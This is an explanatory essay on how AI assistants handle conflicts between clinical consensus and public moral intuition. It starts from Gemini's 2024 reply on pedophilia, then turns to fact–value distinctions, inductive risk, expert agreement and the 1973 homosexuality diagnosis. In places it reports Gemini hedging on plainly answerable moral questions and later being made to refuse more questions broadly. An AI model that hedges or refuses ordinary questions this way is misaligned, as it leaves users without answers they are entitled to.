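# What AI assistants should say when clinical experts and public moral intuition disagree

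## The question and the 2024 Gemini answer that made it public

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions from the public. People ask it moral questions as well as practical ones, and on some of these most specialists disagree with most of the public. The specialists often have a clinical consensus, meaning a view that guidelines, reviews or surveys show is shared by most people who study or treat a condition. The public's answer often rests on moral intuition, a judgement that something is right or wrong that comes without conscious reasoning. Such a judgement can be entirely correct, as when almost everybody sees at once that sexually abusing a child is wrong. The conflict arises when people feel the same revulsion toward those who are attracted to children but have never harmed one, because many clinicians who work with them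 think that condemning this group makes abuse harder to prevent.

In February 2024 a few replies from Google's Gemini turned this into a public quarrel.

### What Gemini answered

On Friday, 23 February 2024, Frank McCormick, a conservative commentator and former history teacher who posts on X as "Chalkboard Heresy", asked Gemini several questions about pedophilia and posted screenshots of the replies. The day before, Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced black Vikings and female popes, and users were already looking for other faults in the chatbot.

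According to Fox News, McCormick asked Gemini "Is pedophilia wrong". The reply called the question "multifaceted" and said it needed an answer "that goes beyond a simple yes or no". It distinguished attraction from action, described pedophilia as an involuntary attraction to prepubescent children, and said that "individuals cannot control who they are attracted to". McCormick also asked whether "minor-attracted people", a phrase Gemini had just used, are evil. The Daily Mail's *Now Google's 'absurdly woke' Gemini AI refuses to condemn pedophilia as wrong* (2024) quotes the answer as "No", with the explanation that many people with the attraction "actively fight their urges and never harm a child". The reply said that labelling everyone with the attraction evil was "inaccurate and harmful" because it could add to stigma and discourage people from seeking help.

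Google responded within a day. "The answer reported here is appalling and inappropriate," a spokesperson told Fox, and promised an update to stop Gemini from showing it. Google sent the same statement to a second outlet, which added it to OutKick's *Google Gemini Won't Say Pedophilia Is Wrong* (2024). Google did not specify in the statement what was appalling. It might have meant a false claim, a missing condemnation, the phrase "minor-attracted", or only the tone, and each would need a different fix.

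The record of the exchange consists of McCormick's screenshots and press reports about them, and the reports disagree about what he asked. According to the Daily Mail and OutKick, he asked whether it is wrong for adults to sexually prey on children. According to The Washington Times (2024), he asked whether it is wrong for adults to be attracted to minors. The difference matters because preying on children is wrong and saying so needs no nuance, whereas attraction to them is a state of mind that a person may not have chosen. Fox's version, in which he asked whether pedophilia is wrong, is the most likely of the three because the reply opens by repeating that wording, "The question of whether pedophilia is 'wrong'".

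Reporters also disagreed on whether Gemini condemned abuse. Fox said it could not outright condemn the behaviour as a moral evil. Dan Pulcrano, in San Jose Inside's *Artificial Intelligence Thinks It's Perfectly Ready to Serve*, wrote that the screenshots showed the chatbot calling it clearly wrong to act on the attraction. The other outlets quoted no such statement from the original exchange. If Gemini made one, it came somewhere below the opening remark about nuance, and most readers of the coverage never saw it.

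Journalists who tried the question got different answers. Fox first got a description of "a serious mental health condition that can have devastating consequences for victims", with no moral judgment. On its second attempt, it got a reply that Gemini could not answer the question and that pedophilia "is never right". The Daily Mail got a reply that called child sexual abuse "a devastating crime" and added that pedophilia is not a choice. Google may already have been changing the system by then, so these replies are weak evidence about what McCormick saw.

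### How commentators and officials reacted

Most of the published reaction was hostile. OutKick's writer accused Google of "treating pedophiles like a protected class". The Daily Mail wrote that the bot "appeared to find favor with abusers". Nothing it quoted supports that claim, since a person can believe that an attraction is unchosen and that acting on it is a grave crime. The Washington Times described an "apologist stance" and cited Fabio Motoki, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia, who thought the answers might reflect a progressive bias from the people Google recruited or the instructions it gave them.

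A few writers defended the answer. Pulcrano's column suggested that Google had simply made its product friendlier to Fox News. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made an exception for this reply in *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), his long and mostly scathing review of Gemini's failures. He called the reply "totally reasonable" and complained that millions of people had heard it described as Gemini not knowing that pedophilia is wrong. He added that Google then made Gemini refuse a wider range of questions. He did not think refusing was safe, because declining to answer, or answering that nothing definitive can be said, also conveys something to the user.

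Officials also complained about Gemini, but about other answers. On 28 February, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, sent Google a letter (Montana Department of Justice, 2024) objecting to the historical pictures, Gemini's refusal to draw white families, and what it wrote, or would not write, about Hamas, the origin of COVID-19 and the Tiananmen Square massacre. He argued that Google had promised consumers "high-quality and accurate" information, so building in inaccuracy for political ends could count as deception under state law. In a June letter from Senator Lummis's office (2024), Senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance raised the pictures, Hamas, and Gemini's refusal to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm. They asked for systems that represent "observable, irrefutable and objective facts". Neither letter mentions the pedophilia answer. A complaint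 about accuracy would hardly have applied to it anyway, because people were angry that Gemini had left out a moral judgement.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo, which Semafor published, that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He was writing about Gemini's text and image responses in general, so the company's only known comment on this answer is the spokesperson's short statement.

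### Where an assistant's answers come from

McCormick's question, as reported, came with no special instructions, so the reply shows Gemini's default behavior, which is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. Developers shape such defaults through training and general instructions rather than writing each one. A developer first trains a model to predict how passages continue in a huge body of text. That text includes clinical papers, newspaper columns and forum arguments, and the model learns to imitate all of them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of different answers, which makes some kinds of reply more likely than others. Written rules guide the people who write the examples and rate the answers. Many developers also add standing instructions to the start of each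 conversation, hidden from the user.

A model can therefore have a default that nobody chose. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reports that Google blamed the image failures on fine-tuning, which was meant to avoid the pitfalls of earlier image generators but overcorrected. There is less evidence about the text model. Fortune (2024) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was still not sure why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. Brin had an interest in saying so, but his account is quite possible given how training works. Whether or not it is true, Google became responsible for the default once it knew about it and could change it.

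Users collected other answers like this that week. Asked whether Stalin or Libs of TikTok, a conservative social media account, had done more harm, Gemini also replied that the question was complex and had no easy answer. Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* (2024) lists several more examples, including a comparison of Musk with Hitler. The statistician Nate Silver, in a post that Stratechery reproduced, called on Google to shut Gemini down after he got such an answer himself. No body of expert opinion holds that Stalin and a social media account are hard to rank, so the hedging looks like a general tendency of the model. The caution about right and wrong in its reply to McCormick was probably never a clinical view, even though it appeared alongside some claims that clinicians do make.

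The same question can also bring different answers on different occasions. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* explain that language models are probabilistic, "always producing new and different responses" to what users type. A screenshot is one draw from a range of possible replies. Suppose a model gives a bad answer once in every hundred tries and ten thousand people ask: about a hundred of them will see it, and one is enough for a headline. A single reply therefore proves that the model can produce such an answer, and tells us very little about how often. (What developers' written rules require on moral questions is a separate matter from how reliably a model follows them.)

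An assistant's default should also be held to a different standard from one doctor's opinion, mainly because it reaches far more people. A psychiatrist who words something badly misleads one patient, who can go to another psychiatrist with different training and different blind spots. When an assistant's default is badly worded, everyone who asks is exposed to the same fault, and asking again in a new window is hardly a second opinion. Musk made a version of this point at the time, calling the affair "extremely alarming" because Gemini would be central to every Google product. He was building a rival assistant and had his own reasons to criticise Gemini, but he was right about its reach. The ethics fellowship programme FASPE has published work observing that people increasingly take personal dilemmas and moral questions to chatbots, so these defaults also reach people who aren't trying to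 catch the assistant out.

A doctor also knows who is asking and would answer each person differently. "Is pedophilia wrong?" might come from a parent, someone who was abused as a child, a frightened nineteen-year-old who has noticed the attraction in himself, or a commentator hoping for a bad answer. An assistant that sees only the question has to give one reply that suits all of them.

### Attraction, disorder and offence

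Much of the anger, and much of the defence, depended on what the word "pedophilia" means. In everyday English it commonly means the sexual abuse of children. Clinicians use it for a lasting sexual attraction to children who have not reached puberty, and that attraction alone. They call it pedophilic disorder if the person has acted on the attraction or if it causes distress or difficulty. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual makes this distinction, and also requires that the attraction has lasted at least six months and that the person is at least sixteen and at least five years older than the child. An offence is an act that the law forbids, and a court establishes it regardless of what a clinician would diagnose.

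The categories overlap but are not the same. A man who has felt the attraction for years, has never acted on it and is not troubled by it has pedophilia, but he has no disorder and has committed no offence. If the attraction severely distresses him, he has the disorder but has still committed no offence. Someone who has no lasting attraction to children but abuses a child because of opportunity or a wish for power is an offender who does not have pedophilia. A person who has the attraction and acts on it fits all three categories, and the diagnosis does not excuse the crime.

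A medical ethics post on the BMJ blogs site applied the distinction between attraction and abuse to news reports that described a politician as "accused of pedophilia". The post pointed out that the accusation was of sexually assaulting a minor, which is "a sex crime and a serious moral wrong". It then argued that society should stop stigmatising the attraction itself and keep its stigma for those who abuse children, whatever their reasons. The difference between attraction and abuse is a matter of definition and observation, but whom society ought to stigmatise is a moral question that a clinician's training does not settle.

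Gemini's reply also blurred the terms by giving "minor-attracted person" as another name for someone with pedophilia. As a clinical term, pedophilia covers only attraction to children before puberty, but a minor can be seventeen. To many readers the phrase sounds like a euphemism, and that alone would have made them distrust the answer.

The word's two meanings make the episode hard to judge. Much of what Gemini wrote resembles what people who work on prevention tell the public. *Am I a bad person if I'm only attracted to children?*, a page from the child sexual abuse prevention organisation Stop It Now, tells readers that some people with the attraction never abuse a child, and urges those who are worried to seek help. Gemini did not invent these claims, whether or not the evidence ultimately supports each of them. But someone who uses the word in its everyday sense had asked whether abusing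 children is wrong, and was told that the matter was multifaceted. For that reader the answer failed at the first line, even if what followed was true. Mowshowitz could call the reply reasonable because he read it in the clinical sense.

The reply could have served both readers, and kept every clinical point, by opening with a statement that sexual contact between an adult and a child is always wrong. The second answer that Fox received was a flawed correction because it applied "never right" to what it had just called a mental health disorder. It condemned people for having a condition, including users who had the attraction but had never acted on it, along with abusers. It did at least tell people with "these thoughts" to see a professional.

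Specialists and the public disagree in similar ways on other subjects. Many clinicians who work to prevent child abuse want people who are attracted to children to come forward before they hurt anyone, and some members of the public see that as leniency. Addiction specialists often favour harm reduction, which means making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop, and opponents reply that it condones drug use. Criminologists tend to ask how a sentence affects later crime. Many people care at least as much about desert, the idea that wrongdoers should get the punishment they deserve whatever its effects, and studies of reoffending cannot disprove that idea.

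## Separating the factual question from the moral one

Studies of reoffending cannot disprove a belief about what offenders deserve because they measure only what people did after their release. They support factual claims, which are claims about what is so or what causes what that evidence could disprove. The belief about what offenders deserve is a value judgement, a claim about what is good, wrong, deserved or worth its drawbacks.

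Simple claims are easy to sort into factual and moral. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes instructions for classifying posts from an online debate forum. The instructions give "GMO foods are harmful to human health" as an example of a factual claim and "The death penalty is morally unacceptable" as an example of a value claim, and they put claims about what people should do in a separate class, policy. Policy claims cause most of the difficulty because they usually depend on both facts and values. For example, whether the state should pay for therapy for people attracted to children depends on whether the therapy prevents abuse, what else the money could be used for, and who has a claim to it.

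### What "Is pedophilia wrong?" contains

The question that McCormick put to Gemini has only three words, but it contains at least five questions.

Whether people choose the attraction is a factual question. Clinicians can ask people when they first noticed it, follow them for years, and see whether effort or treatment makes it go away. Such research could show that people take up the attraction deliberately, so evidence that they don't would be a real finding.

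Whether a person is to blame for having the attraction is a separate question, although people often go straight from "he did not choose it" to "he is not to blame for it". That step assumes, roughly, that we can blame people only for what they control. The principle is plausible and most people accept something like it, but it is not a clinical finding, and some moral philosophers don't rely on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, David Hume thought that moral judgement is mainly about lasting traits of character, and that we blame people for a bad act only when it comes from such a trait or from an enduring passion. He was willing to count even wit, which nobody chooses, as a virtue. A follower of Hume could therefore think badly of the attraction itself, chosen or not, but would also have to give a man credit for a settled resolve never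 to harm a child, since that is a lasting trait too. Clinicians can find out how common that resolve is and how well it holds, but they have no special method for weighing it against the attraction.

Acting on a sexual attraction to children is wrong. This is a value judgement, and it is also the most certain claim in the dispute. Research on the damage that abuse does to children supports it, but it doesn't depend on that research, because a child cannot consent and an adult who uses a child sexually wrongs that child whatever later studies find. It doesn't depend on psychiatric expertise or the law either. In *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?*, the psychiatric researchers Münch, Walter and Müller (2020) point out that some countries allow marriage before eighteen, in some cases with no minimum age, and cite a 2014 UNICEF report estimating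 that about 250 million living women had married before fifteen. They add that sexual acts involving children are harmful even where the law tolerates them, and that every country should forbid them.

How society should treat people who have the attraction is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Researchers can study whether therapy lowers the risk of abuse and whether fear of exposure keeps people from seeking treatment. But their findings can't settle how much risk a community should accept to be fair to a man who has abused no one, or how to weigh his privacy against a parent's wish to know.

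The choice of words also involves both a factual and a moral question. A trial could show that a gentler label makes people more likely to ask for help. Someone who was abused as a child might still object that the label sounds like an excuse, and the trial would not show whose interest should come first.

An assistant that replies "it's complicated" to several questions at once gives the easy question the same answer as the hard ones. The opening of Gemini's reply had this problem.

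### The argument from lower harm

When experts defend a policy that the public dislikes, their argument often has this form:

1. The policy lowers harm.
2. Lowering harm is what matters most here.
3. So the policy is right.

The conclusion depends on both the factual claim that the policy lowers harm and the value judgement that lowering harm matters most. People who work in prevention or treatment may leave the value judgement unstated because it seems obvious to them.

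Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, in a paragraph that appears online as *An Observation which may be found of some importance*. He noticed that writers on morality first reason about what is the case and then, without comment, start saying what ought to be. He wrote that the word "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", and he found it "altogether inconceivable" that this could be deduced from statements of a quite different kind.

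Scholars dispute what Hume meant. In the twentieth century, most took him to mean that no value judgement follows validly from purely factual premises, a rule of logic that the philosopher R. M. Hare and others called Hume's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that others read him as saying only that people first discover right and wrong through feeling. On this reading, once people have those ideas, they may reason from facts to moral conclusions, as Hume himself often did. The dispute makes little difference to the argument about harm, because on both readings the value has to come from somewhere other than the data.

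Hume's point does not imply that value judgements are mere opinion, though people sometimes read it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that the gap can exist even if values are a special kind of fact. The value judgement that abusing a child is wrong, for example, is better established than most findings in psychiatry.

The gap between facts and moral conclusions also affects the public's side of the argument. "Most people find this policy revolting" is a factual claim, which a poll could refute. Even if true, it doesn't prove that the policy is wrong, just as a successful trial doesn't prove that it is right. An opponent who argues from what offenders deserve also needs a moral premise, for example that offenders should serve the sentence they deserve even if this leads to some additional crime later.

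A careful expert might rely instead on a weaker value premise, that lowering harm matters and no competing consideration outweighs it. More people would accept this premise, but an expert who asserts it takes a position on every competing consideration, including what people deserve, and clinical training covers very little of that.

### A programme that the public thinks too lenient

Suppose that a prison service replaces the last months of a sentence with supervised work and therapy, and most of the public thinks this is too lenient. In this invented example, 200 of every 1,000 people released in the ordinary way commit another offence within two years, compared with 150 of every 1,000 similar people who go through the programme. The programme therefore results in one fewer reoffender for every twenty people who take part.

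If the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and counted carefully, they have shown that the programme reduced reoffending among these people over these two years. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to about 83 fewer reoffenders, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Several factual questions remain open, so saying "research shows that the programme cuts crime" goes beyond the data. The effect might fade in the third year or fail in another city. The number of reoffenders also doesn't show how many victims there were or what was done to them, and fifty fewer shoplifters would differ from fifty fewer violent attackers. The researchers followed only people already convicted, so if lighter sentences made other people less afraid of committing a crime, the extra offences would not appear in the results.

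Whether the trial refutes the public's objection depends on what people mean by "too lenient". Some may mean that soft treatment will make these offenders more likely to offend again. That is a prediction, and the trial has refuted it for this group. Others may mean that people who did something serious should serve the whole sentence. That is a moral claim, and even a larger drop in reoffending would not refute it. But insisting on the full sentence means accepting about 50 more reoffenders in every 1,000, along with the harm they do to their victims. If it matters at all whether offenders get the punishment they deserve, supporters of the programme must accept that all 1,000 will have had less than that.

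A third group may mean that the state is making light of what happened to the victims. Researchers could ask victims whether they feel this way. Whether their feelings should affect the length of a sentence is again a moral question.

An opinion poll that asks only whether the programme is too lenient groups all these people together. An assistant can do better by answering the prediction with the trial result, then saying plainly that the result doesn't address what people deserve.

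### How much evidence is enough

The example treats the factual question as free of values, but Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that it can't be, and his argument is well known in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarizes it. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends, in Rudner's words, on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". If regulators wrongly accept that a drug is safe, some people die of its side effects, and if they wrongly reject it, others die of the disease it would have treated. Anyone who sets the standard of proof is choosing between these errors, and the choice is partly moral. Carl Hempel called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis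 inductive risk.

Suppose the trial of the invented programme had been smaller, with only 200 people in each group, and 40 reoffended without the programme and 30 with it. The rates are still 20% and 15%, but the range of uncertainty now runs from about 124 fewer reoffenders per 1,000 to about 24 more. By convention, researchers call a result significant only if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time, and this result does not meet that standard. A report might then say that the programme had "no significant effect", which many readers will take to mean that it does not work. Two people can read the same table honestly and disagree about whether the programme works, because they fear different mistakes. Someone who mainly fears scrapping a good programme would accept weaker evidence than the convention requires, while someone who mainly fears letting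 people off lightly for no benefit would insist on at least that much.

Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument from the final verdict to the earlier stages of research. Its main example is a set of liver slides from female rats that toxicologists at Dow Chemical had given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in a study published in 1978. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some growths and decided by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless tends to make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to more illness, while calling every one cancerous tends to make it look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless regulation of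 industry. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would help, but other liver damage revealed the higher doses.

Experts also disagreed about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. Each dose group had only 50 rats, too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals, so the lack of a visible effect at the lowest dose was consistent with both views. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

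Douglas limited her conclusion in two ways that matter for moral disputes. Values may help decide which error to risk, but they are not evidence, and she calls "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" a bad argument in or outside science. The consequences of being wrong also hardly matter when there is almost no chance of being wrong.

Several philosophers have tried to keep values out of scientific judgement. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to the standards of their profession, such as the 5% convention, so the individual researcher makes no ethical choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the profession may still have built a value judgement into the standard.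 Douglas's slides pose a problem for Jeffrey's argument, because anyone who calculates a probability from tumour counts has already relied on the pathologists' doubtful calls.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) raise the more basic objection that Rudner and Douglas have shown only that science is fallible, not that moral values must make up for what the evidence lacks. They point out that a significance test helps researchers decide whether a pattern in the data is real, whereas accepting a theory takes many kinds of evidence that rule out its rivals. They also expect that letting social values into that process would make scientific disputes harder to resolve, since people have no agreed way to settle disagreements about those values. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) takes a position in between, arguing that an ideal reasoner could avoid value judgements but in some cases ought to make them.

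An assistant has more in common with the policy advisers Steele discusses in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* than with a laboratory scientist. She accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but maintains that such advisers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate results. Someone who asks an assistant whether the programme works wants a sentence or two. "It probably works", "there is some evidence that it works" and "nobody has shown that it works" could all describe the trial with 200 people in each group, but they would leave readers with quite different impressions.

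Jeffrey's advice is still the best for an assistant to follow, even if it does not remove every value judgment from the answer. The assistant can say that reoffending was five percentage points lower, that the trial was too small to rule out chance, and that how much proof to demand depends on which mistake would be worse. Supporters and opponents of the programme could both accept this report as fair. For the larger trial, the assistant can simply say that the programme reduced reoffending, because any reasonable standard of proof gives the same answer.

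### Words that describe and judge at once

Values also enter through vocabulary. Philosophers call a word or concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. The term comes from Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. "Selfish" is a standard example. Calling someone "selfish" condemns them specifically for putting themselves before others, whereas calling them "bad" could condemn them for almost anything.

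Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that such words close Hume's gap. She reasoned that behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it, so a condemnation follows from a plain description. Her critics reply that someone can agree that an act was an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it "lewd", because they reject the sexual morality behind the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not settle the matter, since refusing to use a word does not show that applying it would be false. But the exchange suggests that an assistant could test a word by asking whether a reasonable person could accept all the facts and still refuse to use it.

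Whether an assistant should use the word "abuse" depends on the phrase. Nobody who accepts that an adult used a child for sex has a good reason to reject the phrase "child sexual abuse", and an assistant that replaced it with something neutral would leave out part of the truth. (John Dupré has argued that translating thick words into neutral ones always loses something, because we use thick words where human interests are at stake.) But a person can agree that a neighbour takes an illegal drug every weekend and deny that this is "drug abuse", so an assistant should describe the drug use and let the people arguing about it decide whether to call it abuse.

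Experts have had to make value judgements to apply the term "disorder", though it sounds purely medical. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual in 1973, while the World Health Organization kept it in the edition of its classification approved in 1975. A laboratory test could hardly have settled that disagreement. A working group later revised the WHO's categories. *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases* (Krueger, Reed and colleagues, 2017) explains that the group wanted to separate conditions that matter for public health from private behaviour that does not. It also repeats the existing rule that social deviance alone is not a disorder, and warns that governments and others have used psychiatric diagnoses to silence or imprison people. These are good reasons, but they depend partly on a view of what a diagnosis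 is for.

The diagnosis of pedophilic disorder has the same feature. Münch and colleagues trace how its criteria changed in the American manual. The fourth edition required distress or impairment, but under a later revision of that edition it was enough that the person had acted on the attraction. A man who abused children and felt no distress about it therefore went from having no diagnosis to having one, although nothing about him had changed. Münch and colleagues object that psychiatrists normally define a disorder by harm to the person who has it, while this diagnosis can rest entirely on harm to others, which risks turning a moral wrong into an illness. They would limit it to people whom the attraction distresses or impairs, though they admit that the present category helps to organise research and pay for treatment and prevention. Their proposal would not make abuse any less wrong or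 less criminal. Similarly, the attraction alone is not a disorder under the manual, but this does not mean it is harmless or good. An assistant that reports the classification should say so, because many readers will hear "not a disorder" as "nothing wrong with it".

Assistants have sometimes conveyed a moral judgement by accident by using the word "addict". *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of chatbots in drug and alcohol treatment, describes tests in which language models often used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user had used them first. Special instructions made this less frequent but did not stop it. Another study in the review found that models often wrote of people "with" depression or anxiety, but were much less consistent about addiction. "Addict" describes someone who has lost control over drug use,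 but many people also take it as a judgement of the person's character. "A person with a substance use disorder" avoids that judgement, but the word "disorder" also mixes fact and value. Since no label is neutral to everybody, an assistant can usually avoid the problem by describing what the person does, for example by saying that he drinks every morning and cannot stop.

### Using the separation in an answer

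The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants in real conversations, show that separating factual claims from value judgements is workable but sometimes forced. They classify "You're burned out" as a factual claim and "You deserve better treatment" as a value judgement, and most readers would agree. But they class "You're selfish" only as a value judgement, although it also describes behaviour, and "You have ADHD" only as a factual claim, although calling a condition a disorder also involves a value judgement. Researchers who have to assign each sentence to one category can't avoid such decisions, but an assistant can explain that a sentence makes both kinds of claim and address each separately.

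A simple way to check whether a whole dispute is factual or moral is to imagine that both sides accept every number. If that would end the dispute, it is factual, and the assistant should report the evidence even if most people dislike it. If they would still disagree, the assistant should name the value that divides them and should not suggest that more research will settle the matter. The check is least reliable when the evidence is limited and one kind of mistake would be much worse than the other, because people's values then affect which numbers they accept.

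An assistant also should not decline to make a value judgement just because it has identified it as one. If a user asks whether it is wrong to abuse a child, the assistant should say yes, without adding that science cannot settle moral questions.

Assistants should take the same care when reporting what experts think. Suppose 90% of criminologists support the invented programme. They may agree that it produced 50 fewer reoffenders, and they may also share a belief that giving offenders the punishment they deserve matters little. Their agreement is good evidence about the trial result, but their shared view of punishment mainly shows what they value. An assistant that reports the 90% should therefore say which of the two they agree about.

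## What a clinical consensus is and how far it can be trusted

An assistant that reports what 90% of specialists think also needs to know how they came to agree. "Most experts agree" might describe the result of a careful review of forty trials or of a show of hands at a conference, and a user can't tell which from the phrase.

### How specialists reach a consensus

The strongest basis for a consensus is a systematic review. Reviewers decide in advance how to search for studies and which to accept, then judge the quality of each. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers may combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can repeat the search, so readers don't have to rely much on the reviewers' opinions. But reviewers still choose what to include and what to measure, and two competent teams can choose differently.

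To produce a clinical guideline, a professional body convenes a panel, which turns the evidence into recommendations and usually grades each one by the evidence for it. The scale in the *British Obesity and Metabolic Surgery Society Guidelines* (2020) ranks high-quality reviews of randomised trials highest, followed by studies that compare groups without random assignment, then case reports, and finally expert opinion.

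Many recommendations come from the lower end of such scales. *Scientific evidence underlying the American College of Gastroenterology's clinical practice guidelines* covers 1,328 recommendations on digestive diseases. Only 15% had high-quality evidence, and 52% had poor evidence or expert opinion. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* covers 66 guidelines, of which 32 allowed expert opinion. About 30% of the recommendations in those 32 rested on opinion or on a grade of evidence that includes it. Half of the 32 put opinion in the same grade as weak studies, so readers can't tell from the grade whether there was any study. The evidence on preventing child abuse is unlikely to be better, since trials are probably harder to run there than in these fields.

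The strength of a consensus also differs from the strength of the evidence. The panel for a German throat cancer guideline, *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, defines "strong consensus", its highest level of agreement, as agreement by more than 95% of those entitled to vote. The panel did not systematically search the literature for some recommendations, which it marks as expert consensus, so a recommendation can have strong consensus without such a search.

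Professional bodies also issue statements, which a board or assembly approves. These can be well founded, but they often mix findings with the body's aims. In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association approved a change to the diagnosis of homosexuality and a separate *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973). The position statement makes a factual claim, that homosexuality in itself implies no impairment of judgement or reliability, and then takes a policy position by deploring discrimination in jobs, housing and licensing.

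A survey of specialists is the weakest evidence of these because it counts opinions without giving the reasons for them, and its results depend on who replies. It can still reveal disagreement that a board's statement doesn't show.

### Why agreement is evidence, and when it isn't

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. If each expert has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

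If three experts are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than one expert alone. With 101 such experts, it is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that if each expert is right only 40% of the time, adding more experts makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

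Independence is the assumption that most often fails. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021), and a secret ballot does not prevent this.

Suppose that on four questions out of five the available evidence is sound, and each expert is right 70% of the time. On the fifth it is misleading, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but large groups do much worse than before:

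| Number of experts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

When the evidence is misleading, nearly all large groups of experts get the answer wrong, so adding more experts cannot raise their accuracy above 80%. A second source of evidence with different flaws would help more than another thousand experts who had read the first.

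Shared politics, like shared evidence, can make experts' agreement a weaker sign that they are right. If a profession attracts people of one political outlook, they will tend to err in the same direction on questions where politics affects how they read a result. They may still be right, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had wanted different answers.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It therefore supports trusting specialists on factual claims, but whether their expertise extends to morals is a separate dispute.

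### The 1973 decision on homosexuality

American psychiatrists once broadly agreed that homosexuality was an illness. The first edition of their diagnostic manual, in 1952, listed it as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces the evidence for this view largely to case reports of patients who had sought treatment, and some of the theories to studies of prisoners. Gay people who were content with their lives rarely appeared in either group, so thousands of psychiatrists could agree and all be wrong, as in the right-hand column of the table.

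Researchers outside psychiatry studied people who were not patients. Alfred Kinsey's team surveyed thousands of them and found homosexuality to be much more common than psychiatrists supposed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. Sixty people is a small sample, but even a small sample could refute the prevailing view that all gay men were severely disturbed. According to Drescher, psychiatrists mostly ignored this work.

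Gay activists pushed psychiatrists to re-examine whether homosexuality was a disorder. They disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971 and then won places on its panels. At the 1972 meeting John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* attributes the change to these protests rather than to any single discovery, and people who distrust the decision often make the same point. But the protests explain only why psychiatrists re-examined the question when they did. Hooker's results were more than a decade old by then, and they would have been equally good evidence if nobody had protested.

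The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) contains the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer's case for the change. He proposed that a condition counts as a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or is regularly associated with some general impairment in functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify. He argued that if falling short of what society considers optimal were enough, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism and vegetarianism. He also said that psychiatrists did not need to agree about homosexuality's "origin, significance, and value for human happiness", and that removing it from the list did not mean calling it normal.

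Spitzer's argument combines a finding that many gay people are neither distressed nor impaired with a decision about what "disorder" should mean. He later acknowledged the decision in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, where he called the 1973 change a compromise and argued that the underlying issue was a value judgement about heterosexuality.

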